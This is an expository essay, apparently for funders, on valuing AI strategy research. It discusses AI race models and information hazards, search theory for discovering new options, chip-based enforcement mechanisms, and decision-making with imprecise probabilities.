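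Suppose one farmer's crop survives only in a wet year and another's only in a dry year, and both kinds of year are equally likely. Before they know the weather, the farmers can agree to share whatever grows, so each is certain of half a harvest. If a forecaster publicly announces the weather before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. The total harvest is the same, but before the announcement each farmer faces an even chance of getting nothing. Two AI companies or governments might agree to share the benefits of advanced AI while neither knows who will develop it first, but a convincing public forecast of the winner could end the negotiations.

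This result depends on nobody being able to use the forecast to produce more. If the farmers could still choose which crop to plant, knowing the weather would increase the harvest, and that gain might outweigh the lost insurance. Most strategy research aims to improve choices like planting, so Hirshleifer's example is a reason to consider when to publish but only a weak reason not to do the research.

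### Information in a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies similar reasoning to AI development. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

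If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(2e), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff would be about the same amount. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore gives up if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead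 runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader who is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and teams that know they are weak take the most risk. The table uses the paper's formulas for two teams.

| Range of capability, μ | Enmity, e | Disaster risk if nobody knows anything | If teams know only their own capability | If everything is public |
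|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is the safest condition, and they summarise their result as more information meaning more danger. But the table shows that publishing capabilities can be safer than leaving each team to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this happens when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners.

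Their model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They keep the trade-off between safety and speed but consider two states, and let luck affect who wins. If kᵢ is state i's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

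exp(m kᵢ) / [exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)].

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 50% chance of winning if m is 0, about 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which research approach will work, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one.

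In this model, publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so both states become more careful. Weak states that can't see their rival's capability adjust more slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the ranking changes when m is about 6. The gap can be small even in a very decisive race. For the same μ and enmity, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is public or private.

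Risk is also higher if the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it invests less in safety. This version is probably closer to AI, where several companies release powerful systems and a company that comes second can still deploy.

### How well the race models fit AI laboratories

These are theorems about hypothetical players, and checking that they follow from the assumptions requires no experiment. Whether AI companies behave this way is an empirical question. Emery-Xu and colleagues provide historical illustrations but no evidence about AI laboratories.

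In the missile race of the 1950s, for example, Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without revealing how many they had, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik made Soviet progress public, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues use only one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. They also concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify. They argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive, and American scientists less cautious, as estimates of the uranium required became more precise. But the United States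 also entered the Second World War in those years, which could explain why the scientists became less cautious even if the race had not become more decisive.

The model's assumptions are also doubtful for AI. It assumes that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, but some safety work makes AI systems more useful to customers. It also assumes that capabilities are fixed and the race happens once, but companies release new systems every few months and can learn from each other's products. Researchers might get better evidence by comparing how long companies spent on safety testing before and after learning that a rival was closer than they had thought. They would have to separate the effect of that news from other reasons for a hurried release.

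Even if the model is right, it concerns information about who is ahead. Estimates of how far Chinese developers trail American ones are an example, and in a decisive race, publishing a smaller gap than people expected could make the leader less careful. But much strategy research is about how dangerous a technology is or which safeguards work. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that expected safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the average harm a disaster would do to the states increases. If research convinced both rivals that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, the same reasoning suggests they would become more careful.

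A sponsor could therefore publish findings about danger while showing estimates of each company's progress only to a regulator. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and rivals who can't see each other's progress may find it harder to agree to slow down.

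## Research that discovers new options and considerations

The EVPI formula compares only listed options, so an analyst who relied on it would put no value on research meant to find new ones. For example, a funder who asks Howard's clairvoyant about X learns only whether X helps or harms. If another use of the $100 million would yield 250 units but nobody has thought of it, the clairvoyant's answer won't reveal it.

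Unawareness means not having conceived of some possible outcomes, considerations or options. Some philosophers argue that it undermines every comparison between options, but a funder also faces the narrower question of how much to spend on reducing it.

### Options, considerations and questions

Exploratory research can produce a new option, a new consideration or a better question. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give historical examples of the first two. In 1942 Enrico Fermi created the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. People already knew about electricity and explosions, so the new option was another way to produce them. Columbus's discovery of a new continent was a new consideration. He had presumably thought of reaching India, turning back or sinking, but he could not have listed this discovery among his possible outcomes.

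A consideration can also be a newly discovered link between a familiar action and a familiar outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls, so the doctors were helping to spread the disease. Dai's argument that solving legible safety problems leads to earlier deployment also identifies such a link.

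Finding better questions improves the choice of what to study next. Suppose the invented funder is about to pay for the study of whether X's benefit is 190 or 210 units, which has no value for their decision. If a researcher persuades them to pay for the 80% study of X's sign instead, the researcher adds 34 units, minus any difference in price, before anyone has learned anything about X. Such questions could come from expert interviews or language models, as in the studies of cruxes.

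### What finding an option is worth

Let v be the value of the best option the funder already has, and W the value of the best option that exploration finds. The value of exploring, before subtracting its cost, is

D(v) = E[max(W − v, 0)],

which is the expected amount by which the new option beats the old one. If exploration finds nothing, or nothing better, the funder keeps the old option and the gain is zero. In the invented decision, scaling up X is worth 110 units. A 10% chance of finding an option worth 250 therefore adds 0.1 × (250 − 110) = 14 units.

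The same exploration is worth less to a funder who will also learn whether X helps or harms, because finding the better option makes that answer unnecessary. A funder who will get a perfect answer about X already expects 170 units, so exploring adds only 0.1 × (250 − 170) = 8 units.

Exploring is worth more when the options it might find vary more in value. Suppose X is worth 110 units, and exploring is certain to find a new option that is equally likely to be worth 100 or 120. The new option beats X by 10 half the time, so exploring is worth 5. If the new option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 220, its average value is still 110, but exploring is worth 55, because the new option beats X by 110 half the time and the funder can choose X otherwise.

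That gain depends on telling good options from bad ones before choosing. If the funder's appraisal is right only 80% of the time, the 55 units fall to 33, and if it is right only half the time, they fall to zero. This is a serious limitation in AI strategy, where people still disagree about whether options they have discussed for years would help or harm. A brainstorming session that produces 50 proposals may be worth very little without the slower work of assessing them.

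As with free evidence, the formula can't give a discovery a negative value, because the funder can ignore it. But other people may still act on it. Fermi's work led to weapons as well as power stations. A researcher who describes a new way to control AI developers should consider who else might use it.

### When to stop looking

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out how long to search when each search costs money. He imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes, each with an opening cost and a known probability distribution for the reward inside. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best reward. Weitzman gave each box a reservation price z. Without delays, it is the value of the current best option at which opening the box would just pay for itself:

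D(z) = c,

where c is the cost of opening it. Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once she has a reward larger than every remaining reservation price.

A search that costs c and has probability p of finding an option worth R, and otherwise finds nothing, has a reservation price of R − c/p. If R = 250 and p = 0.1, the reservation price is 250 − 10c. The hypothetical funder already has an option worth 110, so it should start this search only if the search costs less than 14 units.

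The rule can rank one search first even when another offers a larger immediate gain. In Weitzman's example, a firm should begin with a technology that has a 20% chance of success, although the alternative costs less, takes half as long and saves more on average. The table shows the same effect for two hypothetical research programmes.

| Programme | Chance of finding an option | Value of that option | Cost | Net gain if it were the only programme | Reservation price |
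|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 10% | 250 | 5 | 9 | 200 |
| Safe bet | 50% | 160 | 5 | 20 | 150 |

If the funder starts with the safe bet, they should go on to the long shot whether or not the safe bet succeeds, so they always pay for both. If they start with the long shot, they can skip the safe bet in the 10% of cases where the long shot succeeds, which saves half a unit on average. The saving is small, but it shows why Weitzman thought unlikely searches with high payoffs deserved early attention. The low end of a search's possible rewards has no effect on its place in the order.

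Weitzman's assumptions fit AI strategy only loosely. He assumes the rewards are independent, but a discovery about foreign developers could change the value of every option that involves regulating American ones. He thought it plausible that people should open a box earlier if its contents reveal something about the others, but found no simple rule for this. He also assumes that Pandora can't take a box without opening it, but a funder can scale up X without studying it first. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval 2017) shows that allowing this may change both the order of the search and when to stop.

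To use the rule, a funder must also know how good the undiscovered options are likely to be. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, relaxes this requirement by letting the searcher learn about the rewards along the way, and finds that reservation prices still give the best policy for a large class of learning rules. So a funder can start with a rough guess and revise it as results come in, provided there are enough results to learn from.

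### Changing credences after a discovery

Ordinary Bayesian updating can rule out possibilities but can't add new ones, because a possibility with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Karni and Vierø start from a list of actions and a list of outcomes, and define a state of the world as a complete statement of which outcome each action would have. Two actions with two possible outcomes each give four states. Adding a third outcome gives nine states, while adding a third action instead gives eight, because each old state splits in two.

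Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for updating probabilities when someone discovers a new outcome. Every old state's probability shrinks by the same proportion to make room for the new states, so the ratio between any two old states' probabilities stays the same. When someone discovers a new action, each old state splits into a group of states, and the ratios between the groups' total probabilities match those between the old states.

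Suppose the hypothetical funder learns of a second way X could do harm and gives it a probability of 20%. The old possibilities keep their ratio of 7 to 3, so the credence that X is beneficial falls from 0.70 to 0.56, and the credence in the original kind of harm falls to 0.24. If either kind of harm would mean a loss of 100 units, X is now worth 68 units and the funder should switch to default grants. Even a 5% probability of the new harm would change the choice.

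The proportional rule assumes that the discovery provides no evidence about the old possibilities, but it often does. For example, someone who learned that companies deploy sooner when a safety problem is solved might also reconsider how much good the solution would do.

Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't determine how probable a newly discovered possibility should be. They defend this by noting that Bayesian theory doesn't specify where a prior comes from either. Their decision-maker also believes at all times that the current list of possibilities is complete, and so would pay nothing to look for others. The rule can therefore help a funder respond to a discovery, but not decide how much to spend looking for one.

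In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) add an outcome called "none of the above," with its own probability and value, so that the decision-maker can expect surprises. In their example, a sailor knows what can happen on the route to India around Africa, but thinks sailing west might lead to something nobody has imagined.

The invented funder could likewise reserve a 10% probability for unlisted outcomes of X, but none for default grants, because they are familiar. If u is the average value of those unlisted outcomes, X is worth 0.63 × 200 − 0.27 × 100 + 0.1u, or 99 + 0.1u units. X beats default grants, which are worth 100 units, only if u is above 10. A funder who expected u to be zero would therefore reject X.

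With such a reserve, a funder can roughly estimate the value of some discoveries in advance. If u is below 10, research that revealed before the decision whether X would have an unlisted outcome would be worth up to 9 units. There is a 90% chance it would show that X won't have one, in which case X is worth 10 units more than default grants. But this estimate depends on the 10% figure, which the theory provides no way to check. Karni and Vierø infer that figure from the bets a person would accept, so it describes the person's attitude to the unknown, which may be badly mistaken.

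They also allow the reserve to rise or fall after a discovery. Each newly mapped part of the Earth left less to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised many new questions. A strategy question whose answer has reversed several times looks more like the DNA case. The 2014 theory covers only new outcomes, though. Anticipating new actions is left to future work, so the theory can't be used to estimate the value of searching for new options.

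### Thinking of a forgotten scenario

In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) asks how much better someone's decisions would be if they considered possibilities they had overlooked. He calls this improvement the value of awareness. He finds that, for a given set of best-case payoffs, the value of awareness and the value of information add up to a constant.

The working-paper version, Quiggin (2013), has a simple example with two equally likely scenarios. Suppose a funder is preparing for AI progress to be either fast or slow. Preparing only for the scenario that happens yields 100 units, and preparing only for the other yields nothing. A funder who has thought only of fast progress prepares only for that and gets 50 units on average. One who knows which scenario will happen gets 100. A funder who has thought of both and chooses a balanced plan falls in between.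 The table gives invented values for three such plans.

| How far preparations overlap | Balanced plan, units | Value of awareness | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Some | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Nearly complete | 95 | 45 | 5 |

Thinking of a neglected scenario is therefore most valuable when it's cheap to prepare for both scenarios, while a forecast is most valuable when the funder has to choose one to prepare for. This helps show what kind of research to commission, but an outsider who already knows both scenarios has to do the calculation, because a funder who has never thought of slow progress can't work out what thinking of it would be worth. Quiggin's model also keeps the set of options fixed, so it leaves out the discovery of new ones.

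### Building enforcement into AI chips

Funders have acted on at least one option that researchers developed. In August 2024, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argued that governments can impose safety rules on AI effectively only if they can be sure that nobody is breaking them, and proposed using hardware to provide that assurance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) then invited proposals to develop these mechanisms for the chips used in large-scale AI training. It referred applicants to reports from the think tanks RAND and CNAS, and urged them to read at least the memo before applying. The fund ran the round in the second half of the year for three funders: the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson, according to its *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees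 (flexHEGs)* (2024).

Longview Philanthropy, another funder, made a similar call in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which lists several designs and cites research from 2023 and 2024 for each. One is a chip that slows down unless its owner keeps renewing a licence from a trusted verifier. Another would let owners prove which computations they had run without revealing trade secrets.

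A study limited to whether a licensing law would help or harm could easily have left these designs out. They also affect the answer, because a rule enforced through chips might bind some of the foreign developers whom Castro expects to escape American law, if those developers depend on such chips.

The documents show that the funders built their calls for proposals around the research, but not what they would have done without it, or whether the researchers already knew that money was likely to be available. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was also paying mainly to find out whether the mechanisms were feasible. In Weitzman's terms, the research had identified a box worth opening whose reward was still unknown.

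### Estimating the chance of a discovery

The 10% figure in the option-discovery calculation could be estimated from the past rate of useful discoveries. If 20 earlier explorations produced two options that funders adopted, the rate is 10%. But with so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the value of exploring could be anywhere from 2 to 44 units.

Selection bias makes the record less reliable. The chip research is easy to find because funders acted on it, while a researcher who spends six months on a direction and finds nothing useful may never write it up. Suppose every success is recorded but only half of the failures are. The 18 recorded failures then represent 36 real ones, so the true success rate is about 5% and exploring is worth 7 units instead of 14. An exploration that cost 10 units would lose money on average, even though it would look worthwhile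 from the record.

Even a complete record can mislead if researchers found the easiest ideas first. In *Searching for "Arms"*, Fershtman and Pavan (2025) study someone who alternates between examining known alternatives and looking for new ones. If good alternatives get harder to find, the searcher should go back to earlier finds and treat each new search as if it were the last. If searching stays as productive or improves, new finds replace the old ones. A funder who thinks that AI strategy is running out of easy ideas should therefore reconsider old proposals before paying for new ones.

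Small exploratory budgets reduce the need for a good estimate. Suppose an exploration would cost 20 units and has the same 10% chance of finding the 250-unit option. Paying for all of it at once loses 6 units on average. Suppose instead that the first 5 units of spending let reviewers dismiss the 60% of directions that are hopeless. The expected cost drops to 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 11, and the exploration gains 3 units on average. If the reviewers also dismiss a fifth of the good directions by mistake, the gain falls to about half a unit. Reviewers are likely to make that mistake if they ask only whether the work has changed a grant yet.

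*Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants, which volunteers with their own budgets can award quickly, outside the fund's twice-yearly process. A scheme like this could also produce the missing record of failures. The funder would need to log each research direction before the work began, then record its cost, its findings and whether anyone used them.

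## When probabilities are ranges rather than numbers

A funder with only 20 past explorations to learn from can't estimate the chance of a discovery precisely. Some philosophers and statisticians think nobody should settle on a single number when the evidence is this thin. They use an imprecise credence, a belief represented by a set of probability functions rather than one. In the simplest case the set is a range, so the funder might have a credence of 0.4 to 0.9 that X is beneficial. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves "ambiguity".

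A range does not specify how plausible each of its values is. A funder who thought every value between 0.4 and 0.9 equally likely could average them to 0.65, just below the break-even credence of two thirds, and so make default grants. Imprecise credences are for funders who have no grounds for weighting the values equally or in any other way.

### Choosing with a range

X is worth 300p − 100 units, so its expected value runs from 20 units at a credence of 0.4 to 170 at 0.9. Default grants are worth 100 units whatever the credence. Neither option is better at every probability in the range, so the funder can't just pick the one with the higher expected value.

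Several rules could replace that one. Maximality rules out an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. E-admissibility is stricter, and permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one of those probabilities. Both rules let this funder choose either X or default grants. Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest minimum expected value. A funder who uses it makes default grants, because their minimum is 100 and X's is 20. These minimums are still averages over good and bad outcomes, taken at the least favourable probability, and the worst actual outcome is a loss of 100 units.

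### What to pay for an answer

A perfect answer about X has a positive value at every credence in the range. The EVPI is 40 units at 0.4, rises to 67 at two thirds and falls to 20 at 0.9. These figures don't settle what the funder should pay, because each compares the answer with the best option at that credence (default grants below two thirds, X above it), and no single option is best across the whole range. The answer adds between 20 and 120 units if the funder would otherwise fund X, and between 40 and 90 if they would otherwise make default grants.

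The price therefore depends on the decision rule. The table assumes that the funder pays from separate money, with the cost converted to units.

| Rule | Choice without research | Must buy a perfect answer if it costs | May buy it at up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | Less than 20 | 90 |
| E-admissibility | Either | Less than 20 | 67 |
| Gamma-maximin | Default grants | Less than 40 | 40 |

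Maximality permits some odd purchases. At a price of 80 units, buying the answer is not the best choice at any credence in the range. Maximality still allows it, because buying the answer beats default grants at 0.9 and beats funding X at 0.4, so neither alternative is better across the whole range. If the funder can choose by lottery, maximality does rule out buying the answer. At every credence, a lottery with a one in three chance of funding X, and default grants otherwise, is worth 13 units more than buying the answer.

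An imperfect study is harder to value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to update a set of probabilities is to update each member separately on the evidence. If the study that is right 80% of the time favours X, the range becomes 0.73 to 0.97, and X is better across the whole range. If it goes against X, the range becomes 0.14 to 0.69, which still barely includes the break-even credence. Under maximality the funder may then fund X anyway, so they can't say in advance whether the study will affect their choice.

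A funder who uses gamma-maximin would follow the study's conclusion, because doing so is worth 108 units in the worst case, a credence of 0.4, compared with 100 for default grants. This funder should therefore pay at most 8 units for the study, while a funder with a credence of exactly 0.7 could pay up to 34.

### Evidence that widens a range

The unfavourable result widened the funder's range slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55, while the favourable one narrowed it. In some cases every possible result widens the range, which is called dilation.

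Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. Your credence in heads is exactly 0.5, so the bet has an expected profit of 0.1. Before betting, you can find out for free whether the coin matches a second, unrelated event. They match if the coin lands heads and the event happens, or if it lands tails and the event doesn't happen. You have no idea how likely the event is, so your credence in it is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

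If a probability function in your set gives the event probability s, it gives a match probability 0.5s + 0.5(1 − s), which is 0.5 whatever s is. By Bayes' rule, its probability of heads after a report of a match is 0.5s / 0.5, or s. After a report of no match, it is 1 − s.

| Probability of the second event | Heads, if the report is "match" | Heads, if the report is "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
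| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Since s could be anything, either report widens your credence in heads from 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The bet's expected value then ranges from minus 0.4 to 0.6. If you use gamma-maximin, you will decline the bet, because its worst case is minus 0.4 and declining is worth zero for sure. You can foresee before hearing the report that it will leave you with nothing, and that without it you will have a bet worth 0.1. You should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.1 to avoid free evidence.

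The result is less mysterious once you see that the two possible credences in heads average 0.5 in each row of the table. At most values of s, the report is strong evidence about the coin, but you don't know whether it favors heads or tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the upper and lower ends of a range leave out information about the belief, and here they leave out the link between the two columns.

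Dilation changes the choice only if the new range crosses the break-even point. If you knew the event's probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, either report would leave the probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. The bet would be worth at least zero at every probability in that range, so you would have no reason to turn it down.

Something similar could happen in strategy research. Suppose the invented funder has a firm credence of 0.7 in X, and an analyst proves that X is beneficial if a certain foreign government would secretly accept a treaty, and harmful if it wouldn't. The funder knows nothing about the government's intentions and had thought them unrelated to X, so their credence in X widens to the whole interval from 0 to 1. Under gamma-maximin they switch from X, worth 110 units, to default grants, worth 100. Most arguments about AI policy are less clear-cut, and the funder would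 usually know something about the government. But a consideration that makes an intervention's benefit or harm depend on an unfamiliar question can leave people less able to decide than before.

### A committee that can't agree

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give a more natural example. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but how they are divided between the urns is unknown. A coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet that gains 3 on black and loses 1 on white has an expected value of 1 before the toss. Learning which urn was chosen widens that value to a range from minus 1 to 3, so someone using gamma-maximin would pay up to 1 to avoid finding out.

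Bradley and Steele cite Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), which includes a similar decision. Kadane and colleagues also discuss cases where people value ignorance for its own sake. In Bradley and Steele's example, you might not want to know who the murderer is before reading a detective novel. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem about free evidence, because knowing the ending makes the book less enjoyable, so the information isn't free in his sense. The urn case is a real exception to the theorem, because learning which urn it is changes only beliefs. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, likewise argue that ignoring relevant information can be better because it avoids dilation.

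Good's theorem applies to each probability in the set, but it doesn't protect the person who holds the whole set. Bradley and Steele explain this by imagining the set as a committee whose members each have precise credences. In the coin example, one member is sure that the second event will happen, so she takes a match to mean heads, while another is sure that it won't, so he takes a match to mean tails. Each would welcome the report if they alone controlled the bet, because it would raise the expected value from 0.1 to 0.3. But the committee will disagree after either report, and if it settles disagreements by the worst case, it won't bet. All the members would therefore rather that nobody heard the report.

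A real grants board could have this problem even if every member had a precise credence. If any member can veto a grant, a study that divides the members may block a grant they had all supported. The fault is then in the voting rule, which the board can change more easily than its beliefs.

Bradley and Steele reply by changing the decision rule. Under maximality, both betting and declining are permitted after either report, so the member who takes a match to mean heads doesn't know what the committee will do. For her, hearing the report could be worth

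0.5 × (0 or 0.6) + 0.5 × (0 or −0.4),

which gives minus 0.2, 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Not hearing it is worth 0.1. Since this lies inside the range of possible values, neither choice is clearly better to her, and maximality permits both.

They prove that this rule always permits learning free evidence. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the committee might choose any given member's favorite option. One possible value of learning is therefore what that member would get if they were in charge. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of not learning, so not learning is never certain to be better. E-admissibility also always permits learning free evidence.

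This guarantee is fairly weak, because the rule also permits paying to avoid the evidence. In the coin example, it permits paying up to 0.3 to protect a bet worth only 0.1, because a member may fear that the committee will bet only when she expects it to lose. Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better. Such a rule must give up either complete preferences or independence, the principle that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble on A to the same gamble on B. Gamma-maximin gives up independence and can require people to avoid evidence, whereas maximality leaves some preferences incomplete and only permits people to avoid it.

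### Other preferences that make evidence unwelcome

Real people also make choices that conflict with the theorem. Pettigrew uses an example from Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered £1 million bets, people tend to prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In each case they pick the bet whose probability of winning they know.

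Suppose someone who uses gamma-maximin is choosing between the bets "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", and can first find out whether the ball is yellow. Without that information they pick "black or yellow", which has a two in three chance of winning. If they learn that the ball isn't yellow, they switch to "red or yellow", because the chance of red is at least one third while the chance of black could be zero. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. Finding out is therefore equivalent to choosing "red or yellow" at the start, whose worst-case chance of winning is only one in three, so they should pay to avoid finding out.

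The theorem can fail for reasons other than ambiguity. Pettigrew notes that it fails for evidential decision theory, which treats choosing an option as evidence about the world. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* works through a failure under Buchak's risk-weighted theory in which the probabilities are precise.

| | State 1 (chance 1/6) | State 2 (chance 1/3) | State 3 (chance 1/2) |
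|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A pays | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery B pays | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The decision-maker values a lottery by starting from its worst payoff and adding each step up to the next payoff, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. This makes A worth about 0.28 and B about 0.14, so they pick A. If they learn that state 3 is false, B becomes worth 1.22 and A 1.11, so they switch to B. Both lotteries pay nothing in state 3, so finding out whether it is true leads to the same payoffs as picking B, which they consider worse than A before they find out.

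### Planning before the evidence arrives

In all these cases, the person expects to make a choice later that they disapprove of now. Ye replies that they should choose a plan in advance and follow it. In the coin example, betting regardless of what the report says is worth 0.1 under every probability, while betting only after a match could be worth anything from minus 0.2 to 0.3. Someone using gamma-maximin would choose to bet regardless. Hearing the report would then do no harm, so they would have no reason to pay to avoid it.

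Ye argues more generally that evidence adds to the available plans and removes none. If you check a weather forecast, you can plan to take an umbrella only if it predicts rain, but you can still plan to take one whatever it predicts. A more accurate forecast also makes better plans possible. If the forecast is right 70% of the time, you can't use it to plan to carry an umbrella on exactly the days when it rains. So Ye's principle covers choices between two free studies as well as between a free study and none, and it doesn't depend on precise credences or expected utility theory.

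The plan is hard to carry out because, once the report arrives, the bet's worst case is a loss of 0.4, and declining looks better under the same rule used to choose the plan. Ye's principle applies to people who are certain they will follow through. Bradley and Steele instead assume that people can't control their future choices and have to predict them, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens.

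For a funder, the disagreement is partly practical. Before a study begins, a board could vote on which results would lead it to drop X, and make the vote hard to reverse. This would also help with the earlier problem of boards overstating their willingness to change. It works less well when the study might raise a consideration that nobody foresaw, because the board may then have good reasons to depart from its plan.

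### A number that could easily change

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis rejects ranges altogether. He is replying to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen, who explored using ranges, or imprecise credences, to respond to cluelessness, the problem that our actions' distant effects probably matter more than the ones we can foresee, though we know very little about them. Lewis thinks people should still give a single best guess and say how easily further inquiry would change it. He calls a credence fragile if more thought or evidence would probably move it, and resilient if it wouldn't.

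He objects to ranges partly because a single extreme probability can prevent any comparison. If the invented funder's range ran from 0.7 to 0.9, X would be better throughout, but adding 0.4 to the set would remove that verdict, however implausible 0.4 is. He also doubts that people can tell by introspection where their ranges end. This matters here because the comparison between X and default grants changes as soon as the lower end falls below two thirds.

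Another objection is that some ranges never respond to evidence. Suppose you start with a set of probability distributions for a coin's bias, and together they put the chance of heads anywhere between 0 and 1. However many times you toss the coin, the set will include some distributions that the tosses have barely changed, so the range will still run from close to 0 to close to 1. A narrower starting range avoids this. Three independent favourable reports, each 80% accurate, would raise the funder's whole range of 0.4 to 0.9 to above 0.97. But anyone who narrows the range for this purpose needs a reason to exclude the distributions that respond so slowly.

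Lewis's best evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone by the start of 2019, though he knew almost nothing about the politics of most of the 27 countries. No country scheduled one. His average Brier score across his forecasts on the same site was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions (lower is better). Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5 on that site's scale, so forecasters with precise guesses did better than chance. By contrast, someone whose range for the referendum included probabilities above one half couldn't have said that betting against it at even odds was a good idea.

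He concedes that questions about the distant future are harder, but thinks they differ only in degree, since forecasters often have to go well beyond past frequencies. This argument is reasonable for giving numbers on questions that resolve within a few years. It is much weaker for the long-run effects of an AI policy, where nobody has scored the guesses and skill at short-run forecasting may not carry over.

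Fragility has a clear advantage for estimating the value of research. Two hypothetical funders each have a credence of 0.7 in X. The first expects that a year of research would move their credence to 0.68 or 0.72. They would fund X in either case, so the research is worth nothing to the decision. The second expects a 60% chance of ending at 0.9 and a 40% chance of ending at 0.4, which average to the current 0.7, as they should. At 0.4 this funder would switch to default grants and gain 80 units, so the research is worth 0.4 × 80 = 32 units.

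Lewis uses the same distinction to separate questions worth studying from hopeless ones. The moment when you click "donate" might eventually affect which people are born, but no amount of study would tell you which moment is best. Whether economic growth in poor countries improves the long-run future is also very hard to answer, but he expects that an hour or a decade of thought would change his estimate. Studying the second question can therefore be a better use of time than refining an estimate of how many lives a charity saves, even if progress is slow. Lewis suggests "value of contemplation" as a better name for what a person gains when they already have the relevant facts but still need to work out how they fit together.

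The price of 32 units depends on the 60% and 40%, which are precise credences about what the funder will believe later. Someone who can't give a single probability for X may have no better basis for those. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* suggests a less demanding version, giving one probability and a rough chance that it would change by a stated amount. A funder could ask its advisers for both figures, then check whether a change of that size would move the probability past the break-even credence.

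## Whether unforeseen possibilities undermine the case for research

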